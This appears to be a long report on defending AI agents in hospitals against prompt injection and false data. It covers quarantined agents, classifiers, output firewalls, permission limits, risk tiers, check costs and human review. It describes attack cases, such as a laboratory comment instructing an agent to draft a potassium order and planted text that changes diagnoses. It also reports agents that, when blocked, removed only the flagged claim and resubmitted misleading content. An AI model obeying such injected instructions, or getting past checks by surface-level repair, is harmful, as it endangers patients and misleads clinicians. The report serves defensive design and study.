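| Task | Completed without defence | Completed with defence | Attacks that succeeded without defence | Attacks that succeeded with defence |
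|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence barely reduced performance in the first two tasks because the agent needed only a few numbers or time slots. A bug report is harder to reduce in this way. The privileged agent received the type of bug and the lines of code to examine, but not the report's explanation, and its success rate fell by about a third.

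A laboratory comment is probably closer to the first two tasks. The hospital could allow "no comment", "burst red blood cells", "possible drip contamination", "too little blood" and "other". The agent would lose details, such as how badly the sample was damaged, and anything the list doesn't cover. If the quarantined agent chooses "other", the harness should show the original comment to the clinician.

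With this defence, the chosen value can still be false. A hostile comment could lead the quarantined agent to choose "burst red blood cells" for a good sample, and a clinician might then dismiss a dangerously high potassium result. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

Some stricter designs let no untrusted content reach the privileged agent, which may then have to plan every step before the data is read. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that this suits long tasks less well, because the agent can't revise its plan in response to new information. A hospital agent that must choose its next step based on a potassium result would have the same problem.

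### Injection classifiers and output firewalls

A classifier scores text for signs of an attack, and the harness blocks the text if the score is too high. This requires no change to the agent, but a false alarm can remove the whole result, including a correct potassium value. Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false, as with other rare faults.

An output firewall tries to keep the useful part of a tool output. In the version that Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a second language model receives the user's task and the tool output, then rewrites the output without the suspicious content before the agent reads it.

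They ran a GPT-4o agent on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks in which some tool outputs contain planted instructions.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Markers around the data | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Classifier | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
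| Output firewall | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

The classifier stopped most attacks, but it also stopped half of the ordinary work. On another benchmark, of customer service conversations, it stopped every attack, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

The firewall was much better at balancing security with letting the agent do its tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that became less reliable with the firewall and attributed the decline in seven of them to the agent's own mistakes. In the other two, the firewall had removed information the agent needed.

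A rewriting model could also change a number or drop a word such as "not". In a hospital, it seems safer for ordinary software to pass on the potassium value, unit and patient number directly, and for the firewall to handle only the comment.

### A separate model that extracts the data

A parser goes further than a firewall because it passes on only the data the agent asked for. In Yu and colleagues' design, a language model specifies what data it expects from the tool call, what format the data should have and what limits apply. It does this before reading the result, so hostile text in the result can't influence the specification. The model then extracts the matching data and discards the rest.

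This doesn't work well if the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. For these cases, a second check runs the text through a model. If the model tries to call a tool, the check removes the part of the text that triggered the call.

The next table shows both checks together on *AgentDojo*. The attack figures are for the strongest of three attacks, because the researchers' averages include runs without any attack and are therefore lower.

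| Model | Completed without defence | Completed with both checks | Attacks that succeeded without defence | Attacks that succeeded with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The completion figures come from runs without an attack, so they show how much the defence interferes with normal work. It cut the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed by almost half. Much of this drop came from the second check, which sometimes flagged normal data as an attack. A laboratory comment requesting a fresh sample could be wrongly flagged in the same way, because a good agent would respond to it by drafting an order.

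Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of tasks with extraction alone and 72.2% when the extracting model could also read the conversation so far. Llama did worse with the extra context. Stronger models may therefore lose less from extraction, although these results cover only three models.

Extraction does not stop hostile text that contains false data in the right format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent is paying a doctor, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The agent asked for an address and receives one, so the parser passes it on. A comment that falsely reports a corrected potassium of 2.9 could get through in the same way. To catch it, the harness would have to compare the value with the laboratory's own record, as with any other false value.

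### Are the benchmarks hard enough?

An attack success rate of zero depends on which attacks were tested. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found several faults in the public benchmarks, some of which made agents look less secure than they were.

*Agent Security Bench* gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents hadn't selected them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When agents chose their own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In *AgentDojo*, some planted instructions replaced information that the task needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack.

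A third benchmark, *InjecAgent*, doesn't measure whether agents complete their tasks. A defence that blocked every tool output could therefore get a perfect score.

The larger problem is that most of the benchmark attacks were weak and easy to recognise. Attackers have defeated many published filters in adaptive tests, where they adjust their attacks to the defence.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own firewall this way on *AgentDojo*'s workplace chat tasks. They began with the standard attacks, then used more deceptive ones, and finally had a language model revise the attacks in response to the results. None of the standard attacks succeeded against the firewall, but 30.0% of attacks did over all three stages. An earlier filter, PromptArmor, failed in 75.5% of cases.

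The firewall was clearly the better of the two, but a hospital shouldn't rely on the result of zero from the standard test. Of the 30 percentage points, 12.5 came from the second stage, before the attacker had adapted to the defence.

### A hospital reporting system under attack

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the case of a clinical agent. Kearns used the AI Trust, Risk, and Security Management (TRiSM) framework to redesign an application that writes reports on hospital visits. In the original version, one agent had every tool. The new version divided the work among several agents, limited the data and tools available to each, and built the prompts on the server, where users couldn't alter them.

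The new version also screened each report request, including the text fields from the patient's visit, with a risk score:

risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords

The similarity score measures how close the text is to any of 55 known injection phrases. The anomaly score measures how far it is from ordinary requests. Each of five keyword categories found in the text adds 0.12, up to a total of 0.6. For example, a request with a similarity of 0.6, an anomaly score of 0.4 and keywords from two categories would score 0.39 + 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.77. The highest possible score is 1. The system rejected requests that scored 0.70 or more, and logged but allowed those from 0.40 to just under 0.70.

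Kearns tested both versions with five small models and invented patients. Some attacks were in the text fields, and others were in X-ray records that a search tool returned.

| Measure | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through search results | 31% | 10% |
| Successful attacks through text fields | 42% | 25% |
| Accurate reports | 72.5% | 86.5% |

The risk score accounts for at most six of the 43 attacks that succeeded against the original but were stopped by the redesign. The score didn't screen search results, so it can't have caused the fall from 31% to 10%. It rejected only two of the 20 text-field attacks, both of which used generic wording. It rejected no legitimate requests in the accuracy test.

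Kearns suggests that attacks through search results became less successful because the results reached the report writer only as another agent's structured output. This would fit Jacob and colleagues' findings, but the study's logs were not detailed enough to confirm it.

The attacks that still succeeded against the redesign were the most worrying for patients, because 32 of the 35 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. When the attack came through a text field, the success rate for changing the diagnosis fell only slightly, from 76.7% to 73.3%. The report agent was supposed to use clinical notes, so a false instruction that looked like a note fitted its normal task.

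Kearns proposes having software write the values from trusted tools into the report after the model finishes, so that injected text can't replace them. For the potassium task, the harness would print 4.1 directly from the laboratory result. This seems sensible, but the study did not test it.

Another hospital may see smaller gains than those in the table, because the original version was insecure in several ways. Kearns also wrote and scored all the attacks alone, ran each one once per model and version, and did not adapt them to the finished defences.

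### Why permissions must limit the damage

When screening fails, the attacker can use whatever access the agent has. As Willison explains, security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority. For example, someone who can write laboratory comments but has no right to order drugs could put an order in a comment, and an agent with that right could follow it.

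The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. The redesigned reporting system shows why software outside the model has to enforce it. A fixed list limited which tools each agent could call. Seven attacks that had caused the original version to misuse a tool failed against the redesign. In six of them, the model still tried to make the call, but the list blocked it.

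The same principle applies to data access. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes giving the part of an agent that reads untrusted text its own access token, a digital key that opens only a minimal set of tools and records. A hospital could restrict the potassium agent to the patient whose chart is open, and let it draft orders but not submit them. An instruction to retrieve another patient's record would then fail even if the agent tried to follow it.

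A list of permitted tools can't stop an attack that uses a tool the agent needs. The potassium agent must be able to draft potassium orders, and the hostile comment contains an instruction to draft one. *ROPE* (2026) addresses this by checking where the values in a call came from. Before the task begins, a language model reads only the user's request and decides which sources are acceptable for each sensitive value. Ordinary software then blocks any call with a value that doesn't match one from an acceptable source. In tests comparing it with eleven other defences, it stopped nearly all attacks and interfered with far less useful work than the best of the others.

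For the potassium order, the software could accept a dose only from a calculator that applies the hospital's dosing rule to the laboratory value. At 4.1, the calculator would return no dose, so the software would block an order for 40 mEq even if the model had followed the comment. But if the laboratory value were a false 2.9, the calculator would return 60 mEq and an order for that dose would pass. A clinician would still have to approve the draft before the patient received any potassium.

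## How much checking does each action need?

Running every check described so far on every tool output would slow the agent down and produce more false alarms than hospital staff could handle. A hospital can instead sort actions into risk tiers, with the same amount of checking for every action in a tier.

### What makes an action risky?

An action belongs in a higher tier if an error could do more harm, if the harm is harder to undo, or if nobody is likely to catch the error in time. A potassium order for a patient who doesn't need it is risky on the first two counts, because too much potassium can stop the heart and nobody can take back a swallowed dose. A pharmacist or nurse might still notice the mistake, which lowers the risk somewhat.

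The chance that someone will catch an error can matter as much as the harm it could do. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly records a patient's follow-up scan as finished. The error changes only an administrative field, but nobody has a reason to recheck a scan marked as finished, so it could delay the diagnosis of a growing lung nodule.

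### Four published schemes

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and the hospital's systems. The layer approves each proposed action, returns it for revision, rejects it or sends it to a person. Actions fall into three tiers: low for administrative work, medium for clinical actions that staff can reverse, and high for urgent or irreversible ones.

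The tier sets how confident a model must be when a rule depends on a fact it extracts from free text, such as whether a patient's circulation is unstable. By default, ClinGuard treats the fact as unknown if the model's confidence is below 0.9. The threshold is at least 0.95 for irreversible or urgent actions and lower for low-risk drafts. These thresholds are useful only if answers with a confidence of 0.95 are correct about 95% of the time, and Wu and colleagues have not yet calibrated them on a hospital's data.

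ClinGuard was tested on proposed actions with five kinds of planted error, such as an invented policy number or an unfinished task reported as complete. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 errors in tests using records of invented patients and 87.4% of 500 in tests using records from a real hospital. Its checks took about a tenth of a second. However, no proposal in these tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms. The tests therefore can't show whether ClinGuard lets sound actions through, or whether its tiers work better than a single threshold for all actions.

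*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) assigns tiers to whole deployments. The critical tier covers irreversible harm and includes healthcare, while the low tier includes looking up information. One example of a critical deployment is an agent that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. It can read patient data but write only drafts, and a doctor must review every note before it becomes final. Syed and colleagues say they have not validated the framework.

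For genomic analysis, *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) proposes three grades of validation: research-grade, benchmarked and clinical-grade. This proposal, too, is untested.

The oldest of the four schemes comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. Its 2014 framework puts medical software into categories I to IV according to how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's information is for. For a critical condition, software that only informs care is in category II, software that drives the next decision is in category III, and software that diagnoses or treats is in category IV. For a non-serious condition, software that informs care or drives the next decision is in category I, and software that diagnoses or treats is in category II.

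| Scheme | What receives a tier | Tiers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Each proposed action | Low, medium, high | Fault detection tested, thresholds not calibrated |
| Syed and colleagues | A deployment | Low, moderate, high, critical | Proposed only |
| Corpas and colleagues | An analysis | Research-grade, benchmarked, clinical-grade | Proposed only |
| IMDRF | A software product's intended use | I to IV | Agreement among regulators |

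None of this shows that tiers make patients safer. The main reason to use them is that checks take time and some errors matter far more than others.

### One potassium result, three uses

Suppose the laboratory tool returns the false 2.9 for the patient whose true potassium is 4.1. The agent might include the value in a background summary, send it to a clinician, or use it to draft an order.

| Use | Checks | Response if a check fails |
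|---|---|---|
| Background summary | Schema, patient, test and result status | Leave the value out and note that a result exists but is unavailable |
| Message to a clinician | The same, plus the sample's age and a comparison with earlier results | Send the value at once, marked as unconfirmed |
| Draft order | The same, plus the laboratory's own record, the rest of the panel and a recalculated dose | Hold the draft and tell the clinician why |

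The 2.9 would pass all of the summary's checks, so it would appear there. That may be acceptable if the summary shows when the sample was taken and links to the original result. A doctor reading the summary has many other facts to consider and has not yet decided anything.

The message needs more care because the clinician may act on it within minutes. If a check fails, the harness should still send the message with a warning, since a delay could harm a patient whose potassium really is 2.9. But if the result fails the patient check, the harness should report the mismatch and leave the number out, because even with a warning it shouldn't send another patient's value under this patient's name.

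The rest of the panel could show that saline had diluted the sample. Holding the draft order for a few minutes usually does less harm than giving potassium to someone who doesn't need it. If the patient is unstable, the clinician can still order treatment directly.

### Why the tier belongs to the action

The same laboratory search supplied the number for all three uses. If the hospital gave the search tool a single tier, it would either run every check on every summary or let orders through with too few checks.

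Tiers for whole deployments have a similar problem, since one agent can fit two of them. Syed and colleagues put their note-writing agent in the critical tier because it is used in healthcare. But they also list drafting with human review as a low-tier use, and the agent writes drafts that a doctor must approve.

ClinGuard avoids this by setting rules for each step. In its worked example, an agent arranges a nursing facility place for a patient who is being discharged. The agent can eventually send the completed referral documents automatically if every check passes, but a person must always confirm the choice of facility.

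An action's tier can also change with the workflow around it. A draft order that a pharmacist reviews is less risky than the same order sent straight to a dispensing machine. If the hospital removes the pharmacist's review, the order moves up a tier even though the agent and its tools are the same.

### Why must a result be checked again?

A value that has been checked enough for one use may need more checks before the next. Suppose the agent writes a potassium value of 2.9 into a summary at 8 a.m. At noon, a clinician asks it to draft an order for any potassium replacement the patient needs. The agent finds the 2.9 in its own summary, which is still in its context, and calculates a dose of 60 mEq. The value passed every check required for a summary, but nobody has run the extra checks required for an order.

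The harness can prevent this by storing each value with its source, its sample time and the checks it has passed. Before the agent drafts an order, the harness compares this record with the order's requirements and runs any missing checks. If the agent took the value from plain text, such as a note, there is no such record, so the harness should fetch the original result again.

Some checks also expire, such as the one on the sample's age. ClinGuard therefore attaches a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the patient's data to each proposal. The software stops the action if the hash belongs to an older version of the data. Outdated hashes were among the planted faults, and ClinGuard caught at least 99% of them in the records of invented patients.

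### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple comparison of expected costs can help decide which checks belong in each tier. A hospital should add a check if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × w

The terms are:

- p, the chance that the result is wrong
- d, the chance that the check catches a wrong result and prevents the harm
- L, the average loss if a wrong result gets through
- c, the cost of running the check once
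- f, the chance that the check flags a correct result
- w, the cost of dealing with one false alarm

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The right side is its running cost plus the average cost of its false alarms. L should account for the chance that someone catches the error later. If an error would cost 100,000 but staff would catch it four times out of five, L is 20,000.

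Suppose one result in 1,000 is wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong results and flags 1% of correct ones. Running the check costs $0.01, and each false alarm costs $5. These figures are invented.

| Use of the result | L | Average loss prevented | Average cost of the check | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background summary | 50 | 0.045 | 0.060 | No |
| Draft order | 20,000 | 18 | 0.060 | Yes |

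The check is worth adding once L is above about 67. It isn't quite worth adding for the summary, but for the order its benefit is 300 times its burden. Most of that burden comes from false alarms, so a check that takes almost no computing to run can still be a poor choice.

The hardest term to estimate is p, because researchers have mostly studied planted errors. If only one result in 10,000 were wrong, the break-even loss would rise to about 670. That would not change the decision for either use, but it could change the decision for the message to a clinician, which lies somewhere between them.

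The loss from a false alarm also depends on how the alarm is handled. If a check holds back urgent results until someone confirms them, and each wrongly delayed result causes a loss of 2,000, the right side of the rule rises to about 20. That is more than the average loss of 18 that the check prevents. Showing the result immediately with a warning keeps w at 5. Even if clinicians acted on only half of the correct warnings, the check would prevent an average loss of 9, compared with 0.06 on the right side of the rule. For urgent results, the response to an alarm can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the check.

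### Do two checks protect better than one?

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of wrong results, and either one can stop an action. Their protection multiplies only if their mistakes are independent. In general, the share of errors that both checks miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss |
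|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a moderate correlation between the two checks removes about half of the gain from adding the second. False alarms also add up, because either check can raise one. If each check wrongly flags 1% of correct results, the two together flag up to 2%. Using the second check only to confirm the first one's alarms reduces false alarms instead.

The decision rule also applies to a second check, but with a lower p, because the first check has already removed most of the errors. In the invented example, about one result in 10,000 would still be wrong. A second, independent check would then prevent an average loss of 1.8 on the draft order, well above its cost of 0.06. If the second check missed the same errors as the first, d would be zero for the remaining errors, and no value of L could justify running it.

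A schema check and a limit on the value would both miss the false 2.9, but comparing it with the rest of the panel adds new evidence.

### Rules and a model checker in radiology

Eminovic and colleagues tested stacked checks on agents that write to a simulated radiology record. They wrote 48 cases about invented patients, and three radiologists reviewed the cases. In each, the agent had to record whether someone had communicated a finding, prepare notes for a cancer meeting or update a follow-up recommendation. For 43 of the cases, the researchers made a second version in which an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter might name the wrong side of the body.

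These statements resemble the false 2.9 in that they have the right form and contain no instructions. Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, each completed all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for 1,638 runs.

At the lowest level, the software checked the agent's permissions, the format of its entries and whether they concerned the right patient. The middle level added 11 fixed rules. These tested, for instance, whether a cited document existed in its current version and whether the record contained an event the agent claimed had happened. At the highest level, a language model, Gemma-4-31B, also compared each action that passed the rules with the patient's documents, checking for false certainty, wrong dates, contradictions and omissions. All these checks ran just before the agent wrote to the record. If a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason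 and could revise the action up to twice.

In one case, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the referring doctor. A report on the previous day's chest X-ray mentioned that someone had passed on its findings by phone. The agent GLM-5.3 included the X-ray finding in its summary of the scan and marked it as communicated. A reader could have concluded that the doctor already knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to contact the doctor.

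The main measure was the share of runs with a high-severity error, one that could immediately affect the patient's care. The table gives averages across the six agents.

| | Permissions only | With fixed rules | With rules and model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity errors, all cases | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Without misleading information | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| With misleading information | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
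| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Actions blocked | 0 | 196 | 595 |
| Blocked actions that were correct | 0 | 125 (64%) | 404 (68%) |

Together, the two safeguards prevented about a third of the serious errors. The rules alone reduced the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adding the model checker reduced it by a further 3.5 points, which probably wasn't due to chance. Both figures come from an exploratory analysis that pooled the agents, and the effect was too small to measure reliably for any single agent.

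About two in three blocks stopped a correct action. Per 100 runs, the full set of safeguards prevented serious errors in about 6 runs and wrongly blocked about 74 actions, or roughly 12 for each error prevented. The wrong blocks didn't reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise and try again. If a doctor had to review each wrongly blocked action at a cost of 5, preventing one error would cost about 60. That would be worthwhile if the error cost 20,000 but not if it cost 50.

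Some correct work was still lost. In one run, the safeguards mistakenly blocked a summary by the agent MiniMax M3 four times. The agent asked a person for clarification and finished without saving the summary.

The direct costs were low. For the four agents billed by use, a run cost between 1.8 and 7.6 US cents across the levels of protection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 2.9 cents with permissions only to 3.7 cents with both safeguards, and its working time rose from 25 to 30 seconds. The working time of Qwen3.8-27B, which ran on the researchers' own server, rose from 348 to 481 seconds. These times exclude the checker's running time, and the costs exclude the server it ran on. Another model considered for the checker took about 25 minutes per run in earlier tests, so the choice of model can determine whether this kind of check is practical.

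### Why did so many errors get through?

Even with both safeguards, about one in six runs with misleading information ended in a serious error. Agents opened the misleading document 83% of the time, whether or not they went on to make an error. More than half of the wrong statements cited that document, so a rule requiring every statement to have a source would accept them.

Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two agents with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but serious errors did not fall. Sonnet blocked about half as many actions as Gemma, and a similar share of its blocks were mistaken. The sample was small, so a modest benefit is still possible. More likely, the stronger checker didn't help because both checkers read the same documents and were convinced by the same misleading statements, as happens when stacked checks share their evidence.

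The study never tested the model checker without the rules, so it can't measure how independent the two were. But the errors were clearly not spread randomly across cases. With permissions only, 21 of the 48 cases caused no serious error in any of the six agents, while three caused one in all six.

Choosing a better agent made more difference than adding safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of its runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. The safeguards also looked worse with the better agent, because it made fewer errors for them to catch. Only 19% of the blocks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 were justified.

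These rates don't describe ordinary hospital work, because the researchers chose cases with known traps, and nearly half of the runs contained misleading information. The researchers also drafted the case ideas with help from another Claude model, and this may have favoured Claude Sonnet 5.5. The comparison between levels of protection is more informative than the rates, since every agent faced the same cases at each level.

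### What should happen after a failed check?

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A timeout or another temporary fault | A stored error comes back unchanged |
| Repair | A mistake in the agent's own request or draft | The agent changes the flagged part and keeps the error |
| Annotate | A value that the clinician needs now | The reader ignores the warning |
| Abstain | A question that can wait | The clinician assumes that no result exists |
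| Escalate | A risky or unclear case | Staff receive too many cases |

Retrying suits read requests better than orders, because the system may already have accepted the first order.

Repair worked fairly well in the radiology study, but a repaired action isn't necessarily safe. In 41 (24%) of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a serious error remained at the end. Some agents removed only the claim that the rule had rejected and submitted the misleading content again. In the decision rule, d must therefore count errors prevented, not just detected. Limiting repair attempts also helps, as in CLEAR-Med, which allows one repair and gives no answer if that fails.

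Abstaining can leave the clinician unaware that there was a result. For anything above the lowest tier, the harness should report that it withheld a value and name a person who can resolve the problem.

### When the check itself cannot run

A check can also fail to run, for example because the server it needs is down. A system that fails closed then blocks the action, while one that fails open lets it through.

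ClinGuard fails closed, meaning it authorises no changes if it can't confirm the current policy or write to its log. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital then depends on ClinGuard being available and needs a plan for when it isn't. The radiology safeguards also block an action if the model checker is unavailable.

Failing closed can cause many mistaken blocks when it applies to everything a rule doesn't recognise. In the radiology study, one fixed rule rejected any claim about a task's status that had no check of its own. That rule caused 63 of the 125 mistaken blocks at the middle level of protection.

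Failing open can be much worse, as Corpas and colleagues show with an example from ClawBio, a library of genomic tools for AI agents. One tool uses patients' genes to predict how they will respond to drugs. When it received an empty file, it reported that everything was normal and recommended doses for 51 drugs. An agent would have had no reason to doubt this report. The developers fixed the fault, and Corpas and colleagues found that the tool now stops with an error if the file is empty or malformed.

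A hospital can set different policies for different uses of a tool's output. It seems safest for orders and other changes to the record to fail closed. Results that a clinician only reads can fail open if they carry a clear note that the check did not run. During an outage, the potassium of 7.8 from the earlier example would still reach the clinician, but the agent couldn't draft an order from it.

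### A system that only annotates

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report with advice from published guidelines. Four fixed checks compare the report with the calculated risk, the patient's measurements, their changes over time and the cited guideline passages. A language model then judges whether those passages support the advice, but the system never blocks anything.

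The system shows the check results in a panel beside the report. If a check fails, the panel opens automatically and shows the report's claim next to what the data supports. For example, the report might describe a patient's fasting glucose as rising when the measurements are stable. The doctor can accept or override each warning, and the system logs all check results.

The four fixed checks caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 12 correct reports. With only 12 errors tested, however, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74%. The language model caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged none of 20 supported ones.

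Three of the four misses happened because the software recorded the model's "uncertain" answers as passes. Treating "uncertain" as a warning would have raised the number caught to 19 of 20. It might also cause more false alarms in real use, but if the system only annotates, a false alarm takes just a few seconds to read.

Annotation suits DIASENTINEL because its reports support a decision made over months, so doctors have time to look at a warning. It would be a weak safeguard for an agent that can submit orders itself, because an order could go through before anyone read the warning. Shueh and colleagues measured whether the checks were right but not what doctors did with the warnings. Like the monitors described earlier, the checks can't detect a false value in the database.

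### Can a person be the final check?

Most of these schemes put a human reviewer at the top. This assumes the reviewer will notice errors that the software missed, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. In *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

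The study used images and deliberately wrong suggestions, so the rates may not apply to a doctor reviewing a potassium order. But a draft order for 60 mEq is also a suggestion, and it looks reasonable beside a potassium of 2.9. A reviewer who sees only the order and the potassium result has no more evidence than the agent did.

People can also ignore advice that is correct. Corpas and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors used GPT-4 to help with diagnosis. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who used ordinary resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored substantially higher than the doctors, so pairing a person with a model doesn't reliably combine their strengths.

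Frequent warnings make this worse. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in hospital ordering systems. Many overrides were probably right, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient. The danger is alert fatigue, in which people become so used to dismissing false alarms that they dismiss real ones too. In the decision rule, a false alarm therefore takes time to read and also lowers d for later alarms.

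If staff override too many of ClinGuard's decisions, the hospital can try a looser threshold in the background and adopt it only after clinicians have reviewed the results. This should reduce unnecessary interruptions. But a high override rate may also mean that tired staff are dismissing good warnings, so clinicians need to review a sample of the overridden cases before anyone loosens the rules.

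Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Syed and colleagues suggest that a hospital have doctors review every note at first and treat substantial edits as a sign that the agent is making mistakes. A month with few edits could mean the notes are accurate or the doctors have stopped reading them closely. A hospital could tell the difference by adding drafts with known errors to a test queue and counting how many errors the reviewers catch.

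Reviewers are likely to do better with evidence that the agent didn't select or rewrite. DIASENTINEL retrieves the patient's original records from the database without passing them through a language model, and shows them below its report. For the potassium order, the reviewer should see the sample time, earlier results and the rest of the panel before the proposed dose.

The decision rule can also help decide what the reviewer should look at. Suppose a review takes staff time worth 3 and the reviewer catches 45% of errors, close to the rate for the most experienced radiologists. If the earlier checks have left only one wrong potassium value in 10,000, reviewing the number alone prevents an average loss of 0.9 and isn't worth the time. But the draft can also be wrong because the agent chose the wrong drug, misread the request or overlooked kidney disease. If one draft in 100 contains an error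 of any kind, reviewing the whole order prevents an average loss of 90. The clinician's time is better spent deciding whether this patient needs potassium at all than rechecking numbers that software has already compared.
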